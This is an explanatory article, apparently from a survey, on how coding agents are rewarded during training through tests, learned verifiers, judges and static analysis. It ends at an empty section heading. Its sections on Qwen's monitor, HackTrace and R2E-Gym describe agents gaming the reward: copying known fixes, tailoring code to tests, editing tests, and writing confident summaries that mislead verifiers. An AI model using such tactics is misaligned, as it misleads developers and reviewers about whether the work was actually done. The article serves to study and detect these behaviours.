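# Rewards for code that combine tests with learned judges, rubrics and static analysis

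## Why passing tests is an incomplete reward for code

A coding agent is a language model that works inside a software project, where it reads files, runs commands, edits code and submits a change. Developers train such agents partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts many tasks, a program scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. For code, the score usually comes from tests, which are short programs that run the software and check that it behaves correctly. Tests run quickly and need no human reader, but they cover only the behaviour their writers thought of, and much of what professionals want from code is unrelated to its behaviour. Developers have therefore begun to add models that predict whether a change is correct or grade it against a list of criteria, as well as programs that inspect code without running it.

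### From a bug report to a reward

A training task starts from a repository (a software project's files and their history) and an issue (a written report of a bug or missing feature). The best-known benchmark of such tasks is SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 issues from 12 open-source Python projects. Each issue comes from the project's past, so a human fix already exists. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, the model receives the text of the issue and the code as it stood before the fix. The outcome depends on two sets of tests. Fail-to-pass tests fail because of the bug and must pass once the model has fixed it. Pass-to-pass tests passed before the fix and must still pass afterwards, which guards against breaking something else.

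The policy (the model in training) searches the repository, edits files, may run its own checks, and submits a patch, the set of code changes it proposes. The trajectory consists of the policy's messages, its tool calls and their outputs, and the final patch. The training program applies the patch and runs both sets of tests. The test reward is 1 if all of them pass and 0 otherwise. *CodeLift* (2026) describes this all-or-nothing version as a standard recipe for training software agents.

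A reward of 1 means little by itself, since some tasks are easy. Training methods therefore compare attempts at the same task. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used method, the policy attempts each task several times, and an attempt's advantage is the distance between its reward and the group's average. Dong, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Groupwise Agentic Grading and Advantage Redistribution for Code Agent RL*, use the plainest form to train Xiaomi's MiMo models:

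advantage of attempt i = R_i − (R_1 + … + R_n) / n

A positive advantage raises the probability of everything the model wrote in that attempt, a negative one lowers it, and a larger magnitude means a stronger update.

Suppose the policy makes eight attempts and four pass. Subtracting the average reward of 0.5 gives each passing attempt +0.5 and each failing one −0.5. One passing patch changes three lines at the source of the bug, while another duplicates a function, edits two unrelated files and deletes an input check that no test covers. Both get +0.5, so training reinforces them equally. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards*, point out the same problem among failing attempts, where one that found the right code and came close to a fix gets the same zero reward as one that achieved almost nothing. They use the version of GRPO that also divides by the group's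 standard deviation. In this example, that changes ±0.5 to ±1, but the clean and poor patches still get the same value.

| Passing attempts out of 8 | Average reward | Advantage of each pass | Advantage of each failure | Pass–fail pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | none | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | +0.875 | −0.125 | 7 |
| 4 | 0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 | 16 |
| 7 | 0.875 | +0.125 | −0.875 | 7 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | none | 0 |

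A binary reward gives no training signal when every attempt in a group passes or every attempt fails. *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that the signal is strongest when about half the attempts pass, by four measures, including the number of pass–fail pairs. The missing signal matters more as models improve, because a strong policy passes many of its training tasks every time. On those tasks, the attempts may differ only in quality.

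Rewarding the share of tests passed gives partial credit, but it still measures only what the tests check, and it depends heavily on how many tests of each kind a project has. With one fail-to-pass test and 99 pass-to-pass tests, a patch that changes nothing scores 99%. *CodeLift* makes the same objection, noting that one hard test or a hundred trivial ones may cover the same piece of functionality. In *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026), rewarding the share of tests passed sped up early learning but did not improve final performance.

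### Wrong verdicts, and how to measure a verifier

A verifier is any procedure that scores a patch or a trajectory, whether or not it runs the code. It can make two kinds of mistake, which *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) defines for coding benchmarks. A false positive is a wrong solution that the verifier accepts, typically because the tests cover too little. A false negative is a correct solution that it rejects, for instance because a test checks for an exact error message or function name that was not in the task description.

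Both kinds of error harm training. If one of the four passing attempts in the example is wrong, it still receives +0.5. If one of the four failing attempts is correct, it receives −0.5, whereas with an accurate verifier there would have been five passes and it would have received +0.375. Developers can reduce such errors by repairing the tests, which they now do partly with models. But repair only addresses errors about correctness. When a clean patch and a clumsy patch are both correct and both pass the tests, the policy still learns nothing about the difference between them.

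Verifiers are also used after training for best-of-K selection, in which the agent produces K candidate patches for one issue and submits the one that a verifier scores highest. New issues rarely come with tests that can show whether a patch is correct, so this step needs a verifier that works without them. Even when such tests exist, several candidates often pass, and the tests offer no way to choose among them.

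The usual measure of how well a verifier ranks candidates is the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that it scores a random correct attempt above a random incorrect one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking. A verifier with a respectable AUC can still put an incorrect patch first. For example, four correct and four incorrect patches form 16 pairs of one correct and one incorrect patch. A verifier that ranks one incorrect patch first, then the four correct ones, then the other three incorrect ones, orders 12 of the 16 pairs correctly, which gives an AUC of 0.75. Best-of-8 selection submits the top-ranked patch, which is incorrect.

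### What tests leave out

The largest omission is probably maintainability, or how easily someone can change the code later. Lu and colleagues at Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, describe a task in a C++ project that asked for one helper function that all warnings should go through. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the helper, but for warnings several lines long it consistently sent only the first line through it and printed the rest directly to the error stream. The output is identical, so a test of the output passes. If someone later changes where the helper sends warnings, only the first line of each long warning will go to the new destination.

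*Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026) measured the effect by having agents solve a follow-on issue on top of either an agent's earlier patch or a human's. Across four benchmarks and four frontier models, agent code lowered the later success rate more often than human code did, though the effect varied with the model and kind of task. The experiment covers one further step of development, with agents rather than people doing the later work. Problems that build up over many edits could be larger.

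Tests can also miss security flaws, since a function can meet every stated requirement and still let an attacker in through an input that no test tries. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 50 papers, lists security, readability and efficiency among the goals that compete with correctness and are hard to capture in a single number. Reviewers also constantly see patches that change more than the task needs, and pass-to-pass tests catch a stray edit only if it breaks something that a test covers. Projects also have conventions on naming, formatting, documentation and the reuse of existing functions, many of which a newcomer, human or not, has to infer from the surrounding code. For web pages and apps, appearance matters too. A test can confirm that a button exists and responds to a click, but it is much harder to write a test for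 whether the page looks right.

The hidden tests also provide little information about the tests that an agent writes itself. Lu and colleagues check these by running them on the original, broken code, where a useful test should fail. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examines coding agents' fixes for slow software. In 17 of the 28 merged fixes that came with tests, the tests also passed on the unfixed code, so they gave the maintainers no evidence that the fix had done anything.

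### Maintainers' verdicts on patches that pass

The most direct measurement of how much this matters comes from a March 2026 study by Parker Whitfill, Cheryl Wu, Joel Becker and Nate Rush, published by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Four active maintainers, two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest, reviewed 296 AI-generated patches for 95 SWE-bench Verified tasks and said whether they would merge each one, that is, accept it into the main version of the code. The patches came from five models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

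For the main analysis, the maintainers reviewed only patches that had passed the benchmark's tests, and METR counted every patch that failed the tests as a rejection. To check this assumption, METR also had maintainers review 31 failed patches, covering 27 issues, and found one issue on which the tests had rejected valid work. The maintainers knew that the patches had passed automated tests, but not whether a person or a model had written each one. Because nobody had asked the agents to write tests, METR told the maintainers to ignore the usual requirement that a patch include tests, an instruction that favoured the agents.

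Maintainers disagree with one another and with their own past decisions, so METR set a baseline by mixing in 47 human patches that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted 68% of them. About 85% of the human patches were rated at least 80% of the way to mergeable, so most of the rejected ones were close. METR then divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a 34% acceptance rate counts as 50%.

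After this adjustment, the models' maintainer scores were on average 24.2 percentage points below their test scores (standard error 2.7), compared with 34.9 points without it. These gaps imply that the average model passed the tests on about 58% of tasks and satisfied a maintainer on about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment. METR summarizes the result as maintainers not merging roughly half of the patches that pass. Across the three projects, the adjusted gap ranged from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest. Two of the projects had one reviewer each, so this spread may reflect individual reviewers' standards as much as the code.

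Maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. Some patches did not solve the issue, had bugs, or broke other code. These are false positives in the strict sense, which better tests could in principle have caught. Other patches worked but were verbose or ignored the project's standards, and better tests would not catch those problems. The acceptance rate barely changed from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude 4 Opus, but many patches went from failing the tests to failing only on code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on its predecessor mostly in code quality, where GPT-5 was well behind the Anthropic models.

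METR does not claim that the agents were incapable of writing mergeable code. They had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor would revise after review, and better prompting might remove many of the complaints. The maintainers also worked without their usual automated checks. They may have recognised some human patches, since these were already in their projects, which would have raised the human baseline and made the adjusted gap look too large. METR found what it regards as weak evidence that maintainers' verdicts were improving more slowly than test scores, by 9.6 points a year. When the sample includes only the leading models of each period, the difference shrinks to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. An earlier study, METR (2025), also suggested that automatic scoring may overestimate what agents achieve in practice, but it covered only 18 tasks and one model,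 and METR's own staff reviewed the code.

METR studied a benchmark and did not train a model on the verdicts. Its findings still bear fairly directly on training, because the benchmark's tests have the same form as the usual reward. Under that reward, every patch that passed the tests but that a maintainer rejected would have earned a full 1.

### Evidence from newer models

The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and agents have improved a great deal since. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) warns that the benchmark is increasingly contaminated, meaning that models have been trained on the tasks or their solutions, and recommends a successor.

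FrontierCode is the closest thing to a maintainers' review of current models. More than 20 open-source maintainers spent over 40 hours on each task and wrote down what a patch must satisfy before they would merge it. Tests, scripts and language models, rather than the maintainers, apply these criteria to each patch, and a patch that fails any blocking criterion scores zero. In June 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 34.3% on the 100 hardest tasks. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) has larger tasks and stricter criteria. In October, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% on it and GPT-6 Astra 42.8%, down from 54.6% and 53.3% on the preceding version. The newest agents still often miss the standard, but the scores do not separate poor quality from code that does not work, since blocking criteria include both. Cognition also sells a coding agent, so it has an interest in what counts as good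 agent work.

Records of real projects suggest the same, though the evidence is noisier. In *Merged, Not Measured*, maintainers merged 41% of agents' proposed performance fixes and 80% of humans'. Among proposals that a reviewer had approved, the rates were almost equal, at 95% and 96%, so the difference arose before or without approval. Some of it may come from trust in known colleagues, because the maintainers could see who had sent the code. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) found that the odds of needing a later fix were 1.62 times as high for 6,774 merged agent contributions as for human contributions in the same repositories. Little about a contribution when it was merged indicated whether it would need a fix.

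*Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026), which covers 37,623 contributions, reports that on several measures, code quality and later maintenance differ more among agents than between agents and people. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) cautions that conclusions about how long agents' code lasts depend on the measure used, such as whether researchers count lines, files or whole contributions. None of these studies repeats METR's design, in which maintainers judge patches without knowing their source. The claim that tests overrate agents' patches looks well supported, but the size of the gap for the models of late 2026 is an open question.

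### What developers add to the tests

A learned verifier is a model trained to predict whether a patch or trajectory is correct. It does not run the code, and it returns a graded score where tests return 0 or 1, so it can rank attempts that get the same test result. It still predicts only correctness, so developers assess scope, conventions or readability with a judge, a language model instructed to grade the work. They often give the judge a rubric, a list of explicit, weighted criteria that it checks one by one. A rubric can cover the patch or how the agent approached the task. Static analysers are ordinary programs that search code for defects without running it. The simplest kind, linters, mostly check style and common mistakes, while others look for security holes. Static analysers return the same result each time and need little compute, but they detect only the patterns programmed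 into them.

Training then has to combine these scores with the test result in one reward. Masud and colleagues found that a fixed weighted sum is common, and they advise against any sum in which a high score from a judge can make up for failed tests. They prefer designs that count the extra score only once the tests have passed. Wu and colleagues cap the extra reward so that every passing attempt stays above every failing one. Dong and colleagues leave the failing attempts as they are and shift advantage from the weaker passing attempts to the better ones. Using a model as a grader also allows reward hacking, in which the policy earns a high reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. Masud and colleagues therefore ask developers to check throughout training whether success on the task still rises with the reward.

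## Using models to check the tests and the agent's conduct

The most cautious way to add a model to the tests is to keep the test reward unchanged and use the model to decide which results to trust. Before training, a model can inspect the tasks so that developers can drop those whose tests do not match the request. During training, a model can read the trajectories so that attempts that passed by cheating can lose their reward. These checks do not reward a clean patch more than a clumsy one, but they remove some of the incorrect test results that training would otherwise reinforce.

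### Three criteria for a reward

*The Verification Horizon* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes both kinds of check and assesses reward signals by their scalability, faithfulness and robustness. A signal is scalable if developers can produce it cheaply for as many attempts as training needs. It is faithful to the extent that it reflects the user's real intention. It is robust if it stays faithful on unusual or adversarial inputs, and as the policy gets better at finding the signal's weak points.

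The team thinks most existing signals meet two of the three criteria. Tests are easy to run at scale and fairly robust, but they cover only a small part of what the user wants. Judges are also easy to run at scale and can assess things that no test encodes, but a policy trained against them can learn to exploit them. Human experts are faithful and hard to fool, but they cannot read enough attempts. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from Reflection, a company that trains open-weight models, reports more than 100 million attempts in four weeks of training.

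These tendencies all have limits. The maintainers in METR's study rejected many human patches that their projects had already merged, so expert judgment is a noisy standard. Tests are robust only while the agent cannot access the answer or the tests. The Qwen team uses judges to supply the reward for web interfaces and very large projects, but for fixes to existing software it keeps the tests and adds models to check them.

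### Deciding whether a task is fair

The Qwen team builds its tasks from real code changes and confirms that each task's tests fail without the human fix and pass with it. This shows that the tests detect that particular fix, but not that the written instruction requires what they check.

Some of the mismatches are extreme. One instruction read only "do-while loop", but its tests also required support for several unrelated operators. Another referred the reader to a private Slack channel. A third described a package that failed to load when an optional library was missing, but its tests checked plasma physics calculations, so a patch could pass without fixing the bug. The tests for a fourth required a misspelled output message.

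To find such tasks, the team uses an agent as a judge. It receives the instruction, the test script, a working copy of the project and, in one version, the human fix. It reads files and runs commands, typically for 24 to 37 turns, and then answers two questions, with a written reason for each:

- Is the instruction clear enough for an engineer to make a meaningful attempt? The scale runs from 0 (well defined) to 3 (almost impossible to understand).
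- Do the tests match the instruction? They may be consistent with it, stricter than it (a source of false negatives), or more lenient (a source of false positives).

The judge runs three or five times on each task, and the majority verdict is used. The team compared these verdicts with human labels. Precision is the share of judge-approved tasks that people had also approved, and recall is the share of human-approved tasks that the judge also approved.

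| Judge | Clear instruction: precision / recall | Matching tests: precision / recall |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Plus, 3 votes | 97.3% / 92.2% | 74.0% / 78.7% |
| Qwen-Max, 5 votes | 97.2% / 89.6% | 72.7% / 85.1% |
| Qwen-Max, 3 votes | 95.5% / 92.2% | 73.5% / 76.6% |
| The same, with examples | 100% / 85.7% | 78.7% / 78.7% |
| The same, with examples and the human fix | 100% / 83.1% | 75.9% / 87.2% |

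The second question is harder because the judge must interpret the instruction, infer from source code which behaviour the tests exercise, and compare the two. The differences are often subtle. Seeing the human fix helps the judge recognise sound tests, but even then about a quarter of the tasks it approves have tests that do not match the instruction.

The benchmark also looks small. The percentages fit a set with about 77 clear tasks and 47 with matching tests. If those counts are right, the human fix led the judge to recognise four more good tasks and approve three more bad ones. These differences are too small to rank the last two versions with confidence.

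The team then trained an internal Qwen-Turbo model with and without the filter. Filtering improved results on SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers several programming languages, and on the harder SWE-bench Pro, but made little difference on SWE-bench Verified. The team reports training curves but no table of final scores, so the direction of the effect is clearer than its size.

Filtering may help partly by saving compute. The judge found a much larger share of bad tasks among those an internal model never solved than among those the model solved often. A developer who keeps unsolved tasks because they seem difficult may be keeping broken ones. *SWE-rebench V2* (Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 32,079 training tasks, reports a similar pattern. With three tries per task, one Gemini model solved 34% of the tasks labelled clean and 4% of those labelled as having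 a suspected defect.

### How far to trust the task judges

Badertdinov and colleagues also tested judges of issue clarity on 1,699 SWE-bench issues. Three people had rated each issue, and the least favourable rating decided the label. The team chose its prompt for precision, to avoid discarding good tasks. With that prompt, 83% of the issues that a single judge flagged were labelled unclear, but the judge appears to have caught only about a tenth of all the unclear issues. The finished pipeline rejects a task if any of three different models objects, which should catch more. Its text filter removed about a fifth of 41,349 candidates. These figures are not directly comparable with Qwen's, because Qwen's judge explores the project and these judges did not, and the human labels also differ.

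Automatic auditors also disagree with each other. *PAIChecker* (2026) compares its verdicts on 644 tasks with those of SPICE, an earlier tool. SPICE flagged 143 tasks and PAIChecker flagged 281, but they had only 78 in common. Random flagging at those rates would produce an overlap of about 62. The tools disagree partly because they check for different defects. For example, only PAIChecker flagged a task whose official fix broke something else, and only SPICE flagged one where a function's name differed between the instruction and the fix.

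Reflection's design makes the verdicts easier to check, because its judges try to demonstrate the defect. An ambiguity judge looks for requirements in the tests that nothing in the instruction or project supports. Where practical, it writes a reasonable alternative solution and runs it to show that the tests wrongly reject it. To examine the strength of the tests, a second judge lists the requirements before seeing the hidden tests or the human fix, checks whether violating each one would make a test fail, and then tries to write an incomplete solution that passes. A program that wrongly passes is much better evidence than a judge's opinion, although failing to find one does not prove that the tests are sound.

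Instead of discarding a task with faulty tests, developers can have a model repair them, but the new tests may also be faulty. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of verifier errors, cites an experiment in which 61.9% of model-written replacement tests were defective and rejected the known correct patch, so false negatives replaced false positives.

### Checking how the agent passed

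Even on a fair task, an agent can pass by copying the published fix instead of finding the bug, because the tests run only on the final code. The Qwen team had already deleted later changes from the projects' histories and cut off the internet where a task did not need it. It then had a model review Qwen-Turbo's trajectories on the training tasks for seven kinds of suspicious behaviour. On those tasks, 60.0% of all attempts passed.

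| Behaviour | Share of attempts | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieving or applying an existing fix | 4.3% | 72.3% |
| Searching outside the project for information about the fix | 7.0% | 61.7% |
| Searching the project's history for the fix | 21.1% | 56.6% |
| Choosing changes by guessing how the grader works | 8.8% | 56.4% |
| Tailoring code to the visible tests | 30.0% | 51.6% |
| Changing tests or their expected results | 3.7% | 47.3% |
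| Changing test settings or the test environment | 8.3% | 41.5% |

Only the first two are associated with an above-average pass rate, and the correlations are weak (+0.054 and +0.010). The team takes the low pass rates of the other five as a sign that its earlier precautions worked, but agents may instead turn to these tactics when they are stuck. The figures do not compare attempts at the same task, so a shortcut used mostly on hard tasks could raise the chance of passing them and still be associated with a below-average pass rate. Some of the behaviour may also be innocent. Human developers often search a project's history, and in one of the team's examples of test tampering, the agent added a new test file to reproduce a bug.

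During training, the team's monitor checks each trajectory's commands, network use, opened and edited files, and final patch against a list of high-risk patterns. It penalizes the tokens involved in a match, which reduces the reward for using the shortcut. A reviewing agent periodically reads a sample of recent trajectories, mostly ones that passed or triggered the monitor. The team then adds any recurring new shortcut to the list, because a stronger policy may find shortcuts that its predecessor never tried.

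The team calls a pass "hacked" if the attempt triggered the monitor and "clean" if it did not. Averaged over three SWE-bench variants, the share of attempts that were hacked passes fell from 28.57% without monitoring to 0.56% with it, while the share that were clean passes rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. In the unmonitored run, the overall pass rate could stay high late in training while the clean rate dropped sharply.

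The ordinary test score, which is the sum of the clean and hacked rates, fell from 68.8% to 61.1% overall and from 77.8% to 65.7% on SWE-bench Verified. A developer who looked only at test results would have concluded that monitoring made the model worse.

However, a pass counts as clean if the monitor does not flag it, and training penalised one of the two models for triggering the monitor. A shortcut the monitor misses counts as a clean pass, and an honest solution that included a suspicious search counts as a hacked one. The clean rate also understates what the unmonitored model could do, since it might have solved some tasks honestly if it had not taken a shortcut. The fall in recognised shortcuts is too large to dismiss, but the 20-point rise in clean passes is probably not all due to improved skill.

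*HackTrace* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a monitor that reads the policy's internal activations as it writes code. The study collected 173,561 trajectories from the small model Qwen3-8B on programming-contest problems. A separate judge labelled shortcuts in the final files, and hidden tests showed whether the solutions worked, so the labels distinguish attempted shortcuts from successful ones. On problems where the agent could edit the tests, monitors trained only on successful shortcuts had an AUC between 0.133 and 0.650 at detecting attempts, in some cases far worse than chance, because their training had labelled failed attempts as harmless. Training on all attempts raised the AUC to between 0.962 and 0.998. Using the monitor as a strong penalty cut the share of passing solutions that cheated from 82–91% to 1–5%. Contest problems with editable tests invite cheating more than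 most real projects do, so the size of the drop may not carry over.

Reflection uses a blunter rule, giving zero reward to any submission that a judge labels a successful hack. The judge examines every submission that passes the tests, which run in a separate environment that the agent cannot alter.

### Failures in the machinery

A malfunction in the sandbox, the isolated environment where the agent works and the tests run, can produce a false result even when the task is fair and the agent is honest. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes this problem in the training of the KwaiKAT team's coding models. Training kept crashing or improving slowly, and the team spent considerable effort adjusting the learning algorithm. An audit of sampled early trajectories then found that about 16% contained at least one failure caused by the sandbox.

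Two faults were especially common. Disks filled up with the large software images that the tasks need, and the slowdowns caused timeouts that invalidated 6–7% of attempts. Incorrect system settings corrupted the test results on another 6–7% of samples, in effect turning passes into failures or the reverse. In the worst cases, a single fault left the agent with empty tool outputs for about 40 steps. After repairs, each of the two common faults affected less than 1% of attempts, the overall failure rate fell below 2%, and training collapsed about a tenth as often. The sandbox repairs may not explain all of the improvement, because the team also corrected a mismatch in how its system recorded the model's text, which had affected about 40% of samples on very long tasks.

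Such faults can look like a weak model or a hard task, and a judge that reads only the instruction and tests would miss them. When every attempt in a group fails, Reflection has models investigate whether the task was really hard or whether the instruction, environment or grading was at fault.

### When the filter is wrong

Strict rules can waste a lot of data by rejecting good tasks. In one of Reflection's reviews, three model calls assess each of three criteria, and a single valid objection removes the task. If each of the nine calls wrongly objected to 5% of good tasks, independently of the others, the review would discard 37% of them. In practice, models tend to make the same mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine leading judges together provide only about two independent votes. Correlated errors reduce the number of good tasks lost, but also the number of bad tasks that extra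 votes catch.

Mistakes about individual attempts affect training more directly. In the earlier example, four of eight attempts pass. Under Reflection's rule, if the judge wrongly rejects one honest pass, the average reward falls to 0.375 and that attempt's advantage changes from +0.5 to −0.375. If all four passing attempts cheated and the judge catches three, the average falls to 0.125 and the remaining cheat's advantage is +0.875, compared with +0.5 without a judge. In a group like this, catching the familiar shortcuts makes training reinforce the one the judge misses more strongly.

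How much harm an error does depends on whether the policy can learn to cause it. If errors are random, the average gap in reward between correct and incorrect attempts shrinks from 1 to

J = 1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate

With error rates of 10% and 20%, J is 0.7, and training mostly slows down. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) planted various errors in the grader of an arithmetic task. Random errors only delayed learning. Consistently rejecting correct answers in one format also only delayed it, because the model learned to use another format. Accepting any answer that contained a certain word did more damage. With one trigger word, performance stopped improving early, and with another it collapsed almost to zero, even though the initial error rate was low. On this evidence, a filter that removes a few repeatable false positives may be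 more useful than one that removes many random errors. A judge that consistently misses one kind of shortcut leaves the most damaging errors in place.

Weak tests do not always do measurable harm, though. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) preregistered the main hypotheses and analyses, then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 short Python problems. One version of the reward used the original tests, about three per problem, and the other used about a hundred different, automatically generated tests. The weak tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, and nearly half of the solutions they wrongly accepted had real bugs. Yet on new problems, the model trained on weak tests scored only 0.20 points lower, and Zhang's analysis suggests that a gap above 0.75 points is unlikely. The share of false passes did not grow during training, so the model seems to have repeated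 its existing mistakes rather than learned to exploit gaps in the tests. Small models on short problems have little opportunity for the shortcuts that Qwen's agents found, so the result is weak evidence about frontier training, but it does show that a more accurate reward need not produce a noticeably better model.

A filter can also become less accurate as the policy improves. Gupta and Joshi describe a verifier that rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a strong model's. A task judge that runs once, before training, may approve tests whose gaps only a later version of the policy can find. Reflection therefore kept reviewing its tasks after each round of experiments and removed those where a new kind of hack had appeared, although this steadily reduced the number left for training.

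## Learned verifiers that score a patch without running it

A learned verifier can score a patch for which no tests exist, but developers still need tests to train it.

### From test results to a score

Researchers trained models to predict test results before coding agents existed. *CodeRL* (Le, Wang and colleagues, 2022) trained a small "critic" model to predict, from a programming problem and a program, whether the program would fail to compile, crash, fail a test, or pass every test. Tests still set the overall reward, but tokens (word fragments) at which the critic assigned a high probability to the true outcome received larger updates. After training, a similar critic selected the failed programs that seemed most worth repairing.

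Pan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym*, applied the approach to agents working in whole repositories. They ran agents on real issues and used each project's tests to label the trajectories as successes or failures. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 2,636 of these trajectories, half of them successes and half failures. Of the successes, 443 came from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 875 from the agent they were training. The model learned to read a full trajectory, including the issue, the commands, their outputs and the edits, and to answer YES or NO on whether the agent had resolved the issue.

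The verifier's score comes from the probabilities behind that one-word answer. If l_yes and l_no are the log-probabilities of the two words, then

score = exp(l_yes) / (exp(l_yes) + exp(l_no))

Suppose the model gives YES a probability of 0.60 and NO a probability of 0.20, with the rest spread over other words. Then l_yes is about −0.51, l_no is about −1.61, and the score is 0.60 / 0.80 = 0.75.

Half of the training trajectories were successes, but the agent solved only about a fifth of the benchmark's tasks, so a score of 0.75 does not mean a 75% chance of success on the benchmark. Even if the scores matched the true success rate on the training mix, where 0.75 means odds of 3 to 1, the same evidence would imply odds of 3 to 4, or about 43%, for an agent that succeeds one time in five. Correcting for this does not change the order of the candidates, so it does not matter for best-of-K selection.

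On SWE-bench Verified, the agent solved 20.6% of tasks with one attempt. Using the verifier to choose among 16 attempts per task raised this to 32.0%. At least one attempt was correct for 42.8% of tasks, so the verifier achieved about half of the possible improvement. With eight attempts per task, a verifier trained on the mixture reached 27%, while one trained only on trajectories from GPT-4o and Claude levelled off at around 22%. A verifier apparently needs training examples of the kinds of mistakes made by the agent it will grade.

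### What R2E-Gym's two verifiers get wrong

In *R2E-Gym*, Jain, Singh and colleagues (2025) built an execution-based verifier and an execution-free one for the same agent. They sampled 26 trajectories for each SWE-bench Verified task. The agent solved 34.4% of tasks in a single attempt, and 64.4% of tasks had at least one correct patch among the 26.

The execution-based verifier uses a second agent, trained to explore the project and write a script of ten varied tests for the issue. The verifier keeps only the patches with the best result on the project's existing regression tests, then gives each remaining patch one point per generated test it passes. The execution-free verifier follows Pan and colleagues' method, with a 14-billion-parameter model and 5,700 trajectories.

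Choosing patches with the tests alone solved 43.7% of tasks, and choosing them with the learned verifier alone solved 42.8%. Both rates rose quickly over the first few candidates and then levelled off, but for different reasons.

The generated tests often cannot separate good patches from bad ones, which leaves many patches tied. On most tasks, fewer than 20% of the tests gave different results for the best correct patch and the best incorrect one. Many tests passed on the original code, so they did not reproduce the bug. Many others failed on the human fix, mainly because the tests contained errors.

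Jain and colleagues call a test "toxic" if at least one incorrect patch passes it and no correct patch does. Toxic tests are rare overall, but on a small share of tasks they make up as much as 10% of the generated tests. That can be enough to change which patch ranks first, because so few of the other tests separate correct patches from incorrect ones. For example, if a correct and an incorrect patch tie on nine tests and only the incorrect one passes the tenth, the incorrect patch wins.

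The learned verifier's score is continuous, so ties are rare, but the score depends partly on indirect evidence. When Jain and colleagues trained a version on the final patch alone, the best-of-26 result fell from 42.8% to 37.6%. They conclude that the verifier relies heavily on other parts of the trajectory, although the patch alone determines whether the code is correct.

They also looked at which passages received the most attention (the weight a model gives to each part of its input) when the verifier wrongly answered YES to a failed attempt on SymPy, a mathematics library. The top two were the agent's own summaries. In one, the agent said it had reproduced the issue, implemented a fix, handled edge cases and kept backward compatibility. It began the other by saying that the fix worked.

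The example shows how an agent's stated reasoning can mislead a verifier, but it is only one case, and attention doesn't reliably show what caused an answer. The drop to 37.6% may also have occurred because removing the trajectory removes real evidence, such as the output of checks that the agent ran. When Jain and colleagues kept the trajectory but removed the agent's stated reasoning, the result fell only to 41.4%, so most of the lost accuracy seems to come from losing the commands and their outputs. A more direct experiment would hold the patch fixed, rewrite the summary, and measure how much the score changes.

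The distinction matters more in training than in selection, because a policy can earn more reward by writing confident summaries if the verifier relies on them. Showing the verifier only the patch would prevent this, but doing so lowered performance by about five points in this experiment.

### Combining the two

Because the two verifiers fail in different ways, Jain and colleagues add their scores:

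combined score = generated tests passed + learned verifier's score

The sum applies only to the n candidates that the learned verifier ranks highest. All others get a score of minus infinity, which removes them. The regression filter then applies to this shortlist. Since the learned score lies between 0 and 1 and the test score is a whole number, the learned score can only break ties among the shortlisted patches. An invented example with ten tests, a shortlist of three and equal regression results shows the effect:

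| Patch | Generated tests passed | Learned score | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 0.90 | 6.90 |
| B | 8 | 0.70 | 8.70 |
| C | 8 | 0.60 | 8.60 |
| D | 9 | 0.20 | removed |

The learned verifier alone would select A, the tests alone would select D, and the two combined select B. If D leads on the tests because of a toxic test, leaving it off the shortlist prevents a mistake.

With 26 candidates, the combination solved 51.0% of tasks, about eight points more than either verifier alone. Removing individual parts shows where the gain comes from:

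| Selection method | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Learned verifier with existing regression tests only | 47.4% |
| Learned verifier with tests from Agentless, an earlier system that writes them without exploring the project | 48.8% |
| Full combination without the shortlist | 49.8% |
| Full combination | 51.0% |

More than half of the improvement over the learned verifier comes from regression tests that the projects already had. The specially trained test writer adds another 3.6 points. Extra tests were also a better use of compute than extra patches. Going from 16 to 21 candidate patches raised the result from 47.6% to 48.4%, while five more runs of the test-writing agent, which uses less compute, instead raised it to 49.3%.

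R2E-Gym's learned verifier did less well on a stronger agent. In *SWE-World* (2026), it raised the success rate from 55.0% to only 59.4% with eight candidates, with little gain after the fifth. *SWE-World*'s own verifier, which writes a predicted test report before giving a score, reached 68.2%. The comparison favours the newer verifier because it has more than twice as many parameters and the older one was trained on a different agent's trajectories. The result still suggests that a one-word answer is a weak way to judge a long trajectory. Later verifiers reason in words or use tools before answering. *SWE-RM* (2025) argues that selection results are an incomplete measure of a verifier, because a verifier can pick good patches and still give scores that are poor training rewards.

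### Training a model to write better tests

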